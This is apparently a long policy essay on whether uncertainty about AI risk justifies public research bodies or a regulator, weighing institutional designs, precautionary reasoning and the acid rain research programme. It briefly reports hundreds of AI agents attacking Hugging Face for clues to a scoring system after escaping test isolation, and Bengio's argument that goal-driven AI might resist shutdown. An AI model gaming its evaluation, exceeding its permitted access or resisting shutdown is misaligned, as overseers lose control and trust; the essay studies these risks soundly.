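Other industries offer some evidence about when governments do the checking themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined nine systems of safety and financial auditing, most of them American. Public bodies were more heavily involved where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors.

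Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms could do most of the rest under public supervision. But they studied who does the auditing, not whether those arrangements produce better audits. The auditors in their cases also mostly checked whether companies had followed existing rules, whereas a research body would often be trying to find out what the rules should be.

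A government that accepts this advice still has a choice of institutions. The table is a rough comparison of four.

| | Access to models | Talent | Independence | Continuity | Diversity of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | By agreement or law; can hold secrets | Needs special pay | From companies, less from ministers | Good if founded by statute | Low |
| Grants to universities and others | Often no more than any customer has | Uses people where they already work | High, unless companies lend the computers | Ends with each grant | High |
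| Contracts with evaluators | Depends on the developer's terms | Can pay market rates | Weak if developers are also clients | Ends with each contract | Medium |
| Unit in an existing agency | By agreement or law; may lack secure facilities | Usually tied to the agency's pay | From companies, less from ministers | Good, but managers can reassign staff | Low |

Grants are the easiest way to support ideas that companies neglect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety, which are of little use to a company selling today's models. Grants do much less to give researchers access to companies' models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that people who probe the models without permission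 may lose access or face legal threats. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) adds that academics often rely on companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask.

The US government tried a contract in February 2025, when its AI institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. The two were to develop tests together, and developers who took them could choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that governments would otherwise need to build their own testing facilities, slowly and at great expense. Scale AI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its main business is supplying training data, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, so the companies it tests could also be its customers.

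An existing agency can also take on the work. In July 2026 a division of NIST began testing models that developers submit voluntarily. The test data are secret, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the first subjects as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST needed no new institution for this, but these tests are far from showing whether a model would help someone make a virus.

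An in-house institute is most useful when researchers need a company's model, a government's secrets and staff who already understand both in the same building. A university would struggle to provide this. A national laboratory that already works on nuclear weapons might be able to, so even this argument supports a dedicated team more clearly than a separate organisation.

### What the proposals would cost and do

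*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a detailed plan for such a team. The plan would enlarge the existing American centre, which had $10 million a year in mid-2025, into one with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run, for a total of about $490 million to $1.05 billion over five years of operation. The memo came out of a six-month part-time fellowship, and the wide ranges suggest that these are early estimates.

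The centre would test models, fund and conduct research on controlling them, and warn the president of emergencies. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips for its most sensitive tests, compared with 200,000 in one cluster at the AI company xAI, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Security would be harder to provide than the chips, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign government might try to steal. To hold the weights safely, the centre would need a facility with no connection to outside networks, which the plan includes but which would take a long time to build.

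Congress would authorise the centre for five years at first. Government auditors would review it after three, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, would judge the quality of its research. These reviews would give Congress a chance to close the centre if it wasn't learning anything useful.

Brookings proposes something more modest, a permanent agency that would run voluntary tests and employ well-paid, nonpartisan experts. It dismisses extinction caused by uncontrolled AI as a speculative distraction and wants the agency to focus on weapons, hacking and disinformation. Its proposal shows that someone can want a dedicated body without taking misalignment seriously.

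Samuel Hammond's plan, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), is far more ambitious. It would have five functions:

- bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans and agree on safety rules
- build secure government data centres that are cut off from outside networks
- compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test dangerous models in those centres
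- let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models
- provide computing for the government's own AI

Hammond also wanted the government to spend several billion dollars training models more powerful than companies could yet sell at a profit, so that researchers would see dangers years early. He put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at no more than $200 million, and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. His plan would become more expensive each time companies built larger computers, whereas the Federation's centre would only have to test models that companies had already built.

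Hammond's project could compel companies to do things, so it would be partly a regulatory agency. A government could adopt his idea of opening large models to outside scientists without adopting the rest of the project. He saw a market failure in this area because few researchers have unrestricted access to such models, and even fewer can afford the computers to study them.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a very different plan, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would leave the testing to private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, assign them to companies, and pay them from voluntary fees from companies. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour this partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

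The clearinghouse would deal well with the conflict of interest, because auditors would no longer need to please the companies they examined. It would also keep several evaluators in business. But companies could stay out, and those with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* instead proposes requiring companies to pay and share information. It also proposes letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

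A government might not need to run such a fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would give the job to an independent non-profit. Under either plan, though, the money would mainly buy assessments of particular companies or models. Even if every audit were honest, research that is a public good might still go unfunded. For example, nobody would necessarily pay for a 700-person trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, because the result would help every developer without certifying any of them.

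### Objections to a public body

Companies and non-profits may not be doing enough, though some people think they are. The non-profits do useful work, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed, but they are small. AVERI, a new institute that campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, expects insurers and large customers to start demanding audits even if governments don't. But insurers and customers would have much less reason to pay for research on harm to strangers than to guard against harm to themselves.

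Access is a harder problem for supporters of a public body. METR investigated on OpenAI's terms and had to leave out important questions. A government institute that relied on voluntary agreements might have had to accept the same terms. Unlike a non-profit, it could offer companies secret knowledge in return, but only the law could guarantee that they answered its questions. Non-profits could also get better access without a new public body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access before an assessment begins, so that a company can't restrict it when the findings become uncomfortable.

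Pay is another difficulty. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new PhD graduates in AI go straight into the private sector, for salaries that universities can't match. Governments usually can't match them either. The Federation proposes letting its centre, which would need at most 150 technical staff, hire people directly and pay retention bonuses. But the centre would remain inside the Department of Commerce, so a government can relax its hiring rules without creating a separate organisation. If the centre recruited mainly from non-profit evaluators, the country would have no more experts than before. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* recommends investing in training, which could increase the supply of experts but would take years.

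Public money might also replace private money. If a government spends £10 million on human feedback and a developer then cuts £8 million from its own budget for that work, there is only £2 million of extra research. If the government spends the same amount on model organisms that no company wanted to build, nearly all of it is extra. Governments can therefore limit the problem by funding work that companies avoid, though companies' incentives may change. Hammond raised the worry that his project would crowd out or duplicate the work of independent safety groups, and he wanted them to help set its priorities.

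The research could also increase the danger. Training models on human feedback was meant to make them safer, but it also helped make them commercially successful. Delaney and colleagues note that tests of whether a model can copy itself to new computers might give developers a target. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and recommends that researchers report any gain in general ability alongside the gain in safety. A public body could require this of everyone it funds. This safeguard is much less convincing for Hammond's project, which would aim to build more powerful models. Hammond accepted that the project might produce a system nobody could contain, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

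The objection most closely connected to deep uncertainty is that a single institution may settle on one research agenda. People disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe, but a director with a fixed budget has to choose which possibilities to study. Brookings and the Federation both want to strengthen the same American centre, but the Federation wants it to study deceptive or power-seeking models, and a director who agreed with Brookings would spend little on those. A wrong choice could misdirect all of a single national institute's research at once, while a dozen grant-holders with different views probably wouldn't all make the same mistake.

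An institute could reduce this risk by giving part of its budget to outsiders who disagree with it. Letting another agency choose them would be safer, because directors are unlikely to pick their own critics well. The institute could then concentrate on work that requires secret information or copies of unreleased models, and leave most other questions to grant-holders.

That arrangement would suit Narayanan and Kapoor better than a single large institute. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called for more research funding, which they described as one area where compromise between the two camps is healthy. They also proposed several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of one in charge of everything. But they did not ask for a new research institution, and a government could carry out their recommendations through grants and existing agencies.

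## Whether uncertainty alone can justify a regulatory agency

A research body that studies the wrong danger wastes public money, but a regulatory agency that makes the same mistake can stop people from building useful things or punish them for building harmless ones. Some writers still think that deep uncertainty about a possible catastrophe justifies giving officials this power. Others accept the uncertainty but oppose the agency, for several reasons.

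### Coercion based on disputed beliefs

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle implies that a regulatory agency justified by uncertainty alone would lack legitimacy. They consider a forecast a poor basis for coercion because an official who uses one to restrict people must be able to explain the probability to them. Only the forecaster can provide that explanation, and a forecaster who was guessing has none.

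Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy is costly and some people bear much more of the cost than others. For example, a small company may have built its product on an open model, which anyone can download and alter. If the government bans new open models, that company loses a great deal to protect everyone from a speculative danger. They ask for less justification for milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

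Tokson replies that their principle, taken seriously, would invalidate many existing laws and prevent most new ones. Governments regulate many drugs and chemicals, for instance, even though reasonable people disagree about their dangers. This is a good objection to the strict principle, but one could hold that heavier restrictions need better justification. A government could then more easily justify requiring companies to protect their models from theft than forbidding them to train new ones.

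Tokson's side could also appeal to the harm principle, which says that a government may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the harm principle normally covers harms that are severe and probable, but some philosophers extend it to harms of unknown probability if they are severe enough and scientifically plausible. An official would then have to convince people only that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe, not that one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly deny that nobody can rule one out, since they say that nobody can know how inflated the existing estimates are. But nobody can rule out an alien landing either, so the argument depends on what counts as scientifically plausible.

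The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict freedom. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, puts it on people who say there is nothing to worry about. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that the stakes are high enough to demand very strong evidence from them. When evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden will lose. Uncertainty alone can't determine who should have it, because that depends on whether needless coercion is worse than failing to prevent harm.

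### Harms that nobody can specify

Even a legitimate rule must address a harm that someone can identify. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues that current AI regulation relies on risk management, in which a company lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, and adds controls. Howell thinks this probably suits older AI programs, which followed rules that people had written. Newer generative models produce endlessly varied results, and people use them in societies that are hard to predict. If nobody can list the harms in advance, a company can't design controls for them.

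Howell therefore thinks some harm is inevitable while people learn how these systems behave. She wants rules for particular uses instead of general ones, and ways to remedy harm after it happens, including insurance.

These remedies work much better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A company can compensate a customer for bad advice, but if it caused an epidemic, it couldn't compensate the people who died and would go bankrupt long before it had paid their families. Insurance is also difficult because insurers have no past losses of this kind to base prices on.

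A regulator can sometimes guard against a harm that it can't describe in advance. Before July 2026, few people would have predicted that 700 AI agents would attack Hugging Face for clues about a scoring system, but a general rule that developers must isolate agents during tests would have covered the attack. However, OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents and had failed, so enforcing the rule would have required inspectors who could find the weakness that OpenAI had missed.

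Biological misuse is easier to specify. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. Howell's argument has little force against such a restriction, but it would apply to laboratory suppliers, so the need for it doesn't show that AI companies need a regulator.

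### Rules that outlast their reasons

Rules written before a risk is well understood may remain in force long after people know better. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, because later decisions build on earlier ones. They cite nuclear power, where strict rules arguably kept cheap, clean plants from replacing dirtier ones, and the resulting air pollution may have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

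Rules can also fix categories before anyone knows which ones matter. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", which would treat a system that decides claims the same as one that only turns scanned forms into text. Another law might set strict conditions for fully automated decisions and treat all other decisions alike. Companies would then have less reason to develop new forms of human supervision for partly automated decisions.

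An agency may also come to serve the companies it regulates, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it protects them from competitors. An AI agency would depend on a few large developers for much of its information, and might hire many of its staff from them. It could then set licence conditions that those developers can meet easily but smaller companies can't afford.

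In response to the worry about early rules, Bengio argues that late ones may be worse. Laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years or even decades to establish, and nobody knows when AI will match human abilities. To keep the rules from going out of date, he proposes that legislators set broad principles and let the regulator adapt them, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft.

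Companies have more to gain from influencing officials who can change the rules than from influencing officials who must apply a detailed statute, so broad principles make outdated rules less likely but may make regulatory capture more likely. A government worried about both could give the regulator discretion and require it to publish its reasons, though this wouldn't remove either danger.

### Benefits as uncertain as the harms

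Officials who want to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits face uncertainty about both. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people would lose if governments restricted AI. They also think it is unclear whether some restrictions would reduce the danger. For example, products that all relied on a few permitted models would share the same weaknesses. Computer worms exploited a similar uniformity in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

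The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) shows in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that an official can sometimes decide without probabilities. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million, and its benefits could be anything from $150 million to $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that will do $500 million of harm and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits.

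This method fails when the ranges of possible harm and benefit overlap. If a technology's harms and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, comparing the limits of the two ranges can't show which will be larger. Advanced AI is a more extreme case, since its possible results include both human extinction and great advances in medicine.

Sunstein calls it arbitrary for an official to treat every outcome as equally likely. The resulting probabilities depend on how the official divides up the possibilities. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If the official splits "no catastrophe" into "great benefits" and "modest benefits", the chance of catastrophe falls to 33% without any new evidence.

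### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

People who favour early regulation often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains the weak form. It says that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The strong form comes from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a statement. It calls for precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

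Under the weak form, lack of proof is not an excuse for doing nothing. Governments ignored early warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists proved it, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. But the weak form doesn't specify when to act, so a government can accept it without regulating anything. Tokson's more modest claim, that uncertainty does not rule out regulation, is essentially the weak form applied to AI.

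The strong form of the precautionary principle would support a regulator more directly, but it may forbid too much. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) argues that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. This rule would stop a company from releasing a model that might help a terrorist, but it would also stop a government from banning that model if it might help scientists develop a vaccine. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to severe dangers and that the risks of action and inaction are seldom equal (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They may be right, but officials cannot tell from uncertainty alone which risk is greater.

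Sunstein accepted part of the case for precaution. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he compared the principle to insurance and agreed that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He later developed a version for the worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave it three foundations:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of a truly catastrophic loss should matter.
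- Politicians may delay without good reason when they must pay for precautions now and the benefits will come much later.
- Sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the worst outcome.

Only the last of these is about uncertainty. The others would be reasons to guard against a catastrophe even if everyone agreed on its probability.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Tokson's bolder claim relies on maximin, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes. Sunstein illustrates its appeal with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either win you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either win you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. B seems the sensible choice if you have no idea how likely each result is, but you might prefer A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

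Maximin can also give poor advice. Suppose one policy will be worth either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin picks the first, giving up a possible extra 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In a 2006 paper, Gardiner therefore proposed using maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
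2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Loss of control over AI seems to meet the first condition, since experts' estimates vary so widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such estimates helps Tokson, because maximin makes most sense when the estimates are worthless. But Tokson weakens his case by arguing that experts can make useful estimates. If he is right, officials could use those estimates in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation and would have less need for maximin.

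Few people would deny that extinction or an engineered pandemic is unacceptable, so the third condition is easy to meet. The fourth is meant to stop governments from preparing for every disaster somebody can imagine. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that one writer calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". A realistic outcome need not be likely, but there should be scientific reasons to take it seriously, such as a precedent or a sound explanation of how it could happen.

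Biological misuse meets this condition easily, since epidemics have killed millions of people and scientists understand how they spread. Loss of control is more controversial. Bengio argues that an AI system with a goal might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but people stopped them, so it supports only part of Bengio's argument.

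Narayanan and Kapoor compare some of the reasoning about extinction to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the possible reward is infinite. Bengio answers that the chance of extinction from AI isn't tiny, and cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of number. Bengio's explanation of how control could fail is a better reply, because it doesn't depend on a survey.

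Officials have to apply the same standard to disasters that regulation might cause. Winter and Bullock mention that powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. If loss of control is realistic enough to count, these possibilities probably are too.

### Are the gains small enough to give up?

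The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thought climate policy met it, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that a government that cared only about the worst case would raise energy prices enough to increase poverty and unemployment. He says eliminating the worst possibilities of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

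How much people would lose depends on the rule. Roughly 10 million people die of cancer each year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will one day prevent a fifth of those deaths. A ban that delayed this by ten years would lead to 20 million more deaths. A rule that added two weeks of safety tests would lead to at most about 77,000, and perhaps none if hospitals needed more than two weeks to start using the model anyway.

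Bengio would accept finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" if the time went into making AI safe. He argues that doubling human life expectancy quickly would not be worth a risk of everyone dying. Some philosophers similarly interpret the second condition as saying that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This is persuasive when the choice is between losing money and losing lives, but less so when people will die either way, unless extinction is worse than any number of deaths that humanity could survive. People who care about future generations often think it is, but reasonable people differ on this value judgement.

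Sunstein adds that a government may face many possible catastrophes at once. If it followed maximin for each one, it could spend so much on the first few that it had nothing left for lesser hazards, including some with a 90% chance of happening. The government would have to weigh an expensive AI policy against protection from those hazards and against the benefits of AI.

A rule requiring developers to isolate agents during tests could meet the second condition, because it would give up very little. A ban on advanced AI clearly would not. Whether a licensing system met it would depend on how long the agency took to decide and how many useful models it refused.

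### What if the rule might not work?

Even a cheap rule may not prevent the catastrophe, and this creates a problem for Tokson's use of maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Officials could add a chemical called iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists have three opinions about whether the treatment would help. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the results are:

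| Policy | Only treatment would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

An official who follows maximin chooses to do nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is −12 and the worst result of treating the lake is −17. In that case, the lake dies and the animals suffer as well.

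AI regulation has the same structure if a catastrophe could happen despite the rules, for instance because a company in another country ignored them. The worst outcome with rules would then be the catastrophe plus the cost of the rules, so someone who followed maximin strictly would prefer no rules. The earlier example avoided this result only because it assumed the rules would prevent all the harm.

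Tokson says regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. Reducing a risk usually means making something less likely, but maximin doesn't depend on likelihood. He could instead use minimax regret, which favours treating the lake because treatment falls short of the best choice by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7. But to apply that rule to AI, he would have to compare the size of the catastrophe with that of the lost benefits, and both are unknown.

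Tokson could also drop the idea that ignorance of probabilities justifies precaution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) contrasts two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is a dislike of unknown probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle.

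This would give Tokson a stronger argument, because officials could consider that a rule makes a catastrophe less likely even if it can't guarantee safety. But it would no longer be an argument from uncertainty. If scientists discovered that the chance of extinction from AI was exactly 5%, a supporter of risk-avoidance would have as much reason as before to want protection, and probably more.

### Acting too early and acting too late

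Supporters of a regulator can still argue that waiting for better knowledge is dangerous. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can control it easily but doesn't know enough to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, for example, but few people then could have predicted traffic jams and suburbs. By 1960 both were well known, but millions of people had homes they could reach only by car.

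Under the Collingridge dilemma, early rules may entrench a bad guess, and late ones may fail because people already depend on the technology. The dilemma doesn't settle which mistake a government should risk, but Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this might favour a short delay before a company publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall the weights after publication, while a government can lift the delay.

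Regulation sometimes works even when it comes after the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading probably helped to cause. Regulators responded with new limits, including "circuit breakers" that halt trading. They could learn from the crash because the markets survived it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most problems with AI to be survivable too, but Bengio fears one that would leave no chance to write better rules afterward.

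Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" but put more emphasis on speed. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Collingridge assumed that knowledge would eventually catch up with the technology. But if AI keeps changing faster than researchers can study it, an official who waits may learn a lot about last year's models and still know little about the newest ones.

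The 2026 edition of their report keeps the dilemma as its central problem. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio supports regulation in his own essay, so the step from the evidence to that policy is his judgement and doesn't carry the authority of the report's hundred or so contributors.

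### Does uncertainty favour research over rules?

Narayanan and Kapoor support research funding but oppose restrictions on AI development, because only the restrictions limit anyone's freedom. On this view, uncertainty about AI risks supports funding research but not restricting development.

The difference between justifying research and justifying regulation is partly a matter of degree. A mistaken research programme mainly wastes taxpayers' money, while a mistaken rule can close businesses or keep a useful medicine from patients. Research therefore needs the least justification, a mild rule such as a duty to report accidents needs somewhat more, and a ban needs much more.

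The case for a rule also depends on what people are uncertain about. It can remain intact when they are uncertain about the danger, but uncertainty about the remedy weakens it and strengthens the case for research. Parents who put a gate at the top of the stairs don't know how likely their toddler is to fall, but they know that the gate works and costs little. If the child has an allergic reaction and nobody knows the cause, they have no comparable remedy. They could stop serving every food the child has eaten, but getting a test would be better.

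Research can't replace rules in every situation, though. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. A government that funded only research would fail that test if a catastrophe came before the results.

Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a regulatory agency. It doesn't justify a research body either, since a study that can't change any decision is worth nothing to the people making it. A case for a regulator needs further premises:

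1. **Severity.** The harm would be so great that money could not make up for it afterwards.
2. **Irreversibility.** People could not correct the mistake after seeing the damage.
3. **Plausibility.** There are scientific reasons to think the harm could happen.
4. **A rule that would work.** Officials can name a rule that would make the harm less likely or less severe, even if some people disobey it.
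5. **An acceptable cost.** The rule would not give up too many of AI's benefits or create a comparable danger.
6. **Urgency.** The harm could come before research produced a better rule.
7. **A need for an agency.** Applying the rule takes continuing expert judgement that courts and existing agencies can't provide.

Most of these premises hold fairly well for biological misuse. The harm is severe and plausible, and officials can name obstacles worth keeping, such as limits on dangerous materials. Companies could also refuse to help with the most dangerous laboratory procedures. Few people need that help, although legitimate scientists would need a way to get it. The last premise is less certain, because existing agencies might be able to enforce such rules.

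Loss of control satisfies the first two premises almost by definition, since it means that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The fourth and fifth premises are much harder to satisfy together. Bengio says nobody can yet demonstrate reliable control even over current advanced systems. If he is right, requiring companies to prove control before building a more capable system would amount to a ban. A ban might work if every country enforced it, but people would lose most of the benefits of more capable systems for as long as it lasted. Less restrictive rules, such as isolating agents or having outsiders test them, would preserve much more of those benefits, but nobody knows how much they would reduce the danger.

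Sunstein is closer to Tokson than his criticism of maximin might suggest. He thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he includes AI among his examples. He is willing to accept too many precautions as a result. But he also wants regulators to consider what they would lose, including the chance that a new technology will bring "miracles". A government that took his advice on loss of control would have good reason to adopt rules with small downsides now, but it would need much better evidence before adopting rules with large ones.

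## Precedents: research and investigation kept apart from regulation

Governments had to act on poor evidence long before AI became a concern. The United States has several times assigned research or investigation to one public body and left the decisions to others. Four such bodies have worked on acid rain, new technology in general, asteroids and transport accidents. None could order a company to change its practices, so all four count as research bodies, but politicians and officials made far more use of some than of others.

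### Ten years of research on acid rain

By the late 1970s, scientists knew that sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from burning coal and other fuels, were making rain more acidic, and that this was probably harming some lakes. People also suspected harm to crops, forests, buildings and human health, but the data were minimal, as Kulp recalls in *Acid Rain*.

In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year program in which several federal agencies would identify the causes of acid rain, measure its effects and work out what to do about them. Riordan reports in *Acid Deposition* that the annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. *No Pap*, a 1990 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the total at about $500 million.

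Riordan managed part of the research for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and took part in talks with Canada, where scientists from the two countries disagreed about the extent of the damage. They had found fewer than 180 badly acidified lakes in the northeastern United States and fewer than 100 in Canada, mostly in places with a known problem. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate to thousands of unstudied lakes. The Americans refused, because nearby smelters had polluted some of the known lakes and soil and rock vary from one lake to the next.

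They also disagreed about how much pollution was safe. The Canadians proposed a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, since they had seen no acidic lakes below that level. The Americans pointed to evidence from Norway and Sweden that lakes could turn acidic at 10 kilograms. The Americans preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each of several pollution levels and let politicians choose a level.

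Research could settle much of this. From 1984, NAPAP scientists surveyed a statistical sample of lakes instead of relying on the known cases. By 1990 they had found that industrial pollution caused most of the acidification in the eastern United States, but that only 4% of the lakes they sampled were acidic. They found no evidence of harm to crops. This kind of work suited the subject because scientists broadly agreed on how acid gets into a lake and could go out and measure it. Researchers who study loss of control over AI don't broadly agree on how it would happen, and they can't go out and measure it.

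### Why the findings had so little effect

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 made power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. Russell concluded in *NAPAP* that the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program had virtually no influence on that law. Russell had chaired a board that reviewed the programme, and admired its science.

Congress had expected a series of assessments that would use the science to compare policy options. The first was due in 1985 but appeared in 1987. Managers had underestimated the time and staff they needed to review it, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. Pielke and Betsill's *Policy for science for policy* (1997), a peer-reviewed comparison of acid rain with ozone, also attributes the delay to a new director, who moved the programme's effort from policy and economics to natural science, and to the breakup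 of the group responsible for assessments. Two more planned assessments never appeared. The final one came too late for the debate, and a congressional staffer called it "totally irrelevant" to the new law.

Lateness can't be the whole explanation, since Reason printed the main findings in June 1990, five months before President George H. W. Bush signed the law. Anyone in Congress could have read that 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic, but they could not easily find out what different policies would do, such as making power stations cut emissions five years earlier or later. Russell's board found that assessment had received less than a tenth of the money. As a result, each side could quote the findings that suited it.

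Politics also interfered. Ronald Reagan opposed new controls, and critics complained that the executive summary of the 1987 assessment did not match its scientific chapters. The summary emphasised that lakes and forests were unlikely to get worse abruptly. Bush wanted new controls, and a former head of another federal science agency said officials were in no hurry to publish the final report because it did not support all of Bush's plans. A research body inside the government can therefore have trouble with political leaders on either side of a dispute.

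Some people judge the programme more favourably. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the 1990 law as the programme's legacy, though the law could have followed the research without resulting from it. Pielke and Betsill think calling the programme "irrelevant" goes too far, because some findings reached politicians indirectly.

The programme had a clearer role after 1990, when the new law required it to report to Congress on the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the controls. According to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, a later report found that power stations had cut emissions by far more than the law's goals, at a fraction of the predicted cost.

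That result suggests that NAPAP had neglected one of the most useful questions. Opponents had argued that controls would probably cost as much as $4 billion a year for up to 20 years. Yet the programme cut back its economic work and, by Riordan's account, funded no research on cleaner ways to burn coal. If better analysis had shown how to save 1% of that cost, the savings over 20 years would have been $800 million, more than the cost of the whole programme.

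### Did the research postpone action?

Critics of such programmes suspect that politicians fund research to put off a decision. The history of acid rain offers some evidence of this. By 1981 many scientists had concluded that pollution had helped acidify several hundred lakes. Reagan and congressmen from Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal still opposed controls, and the congressmen wanted to "do more research before making a decision". Riordan, who had reason to defend the programme, writes that the United States conducted it "in the absence of a political solution".

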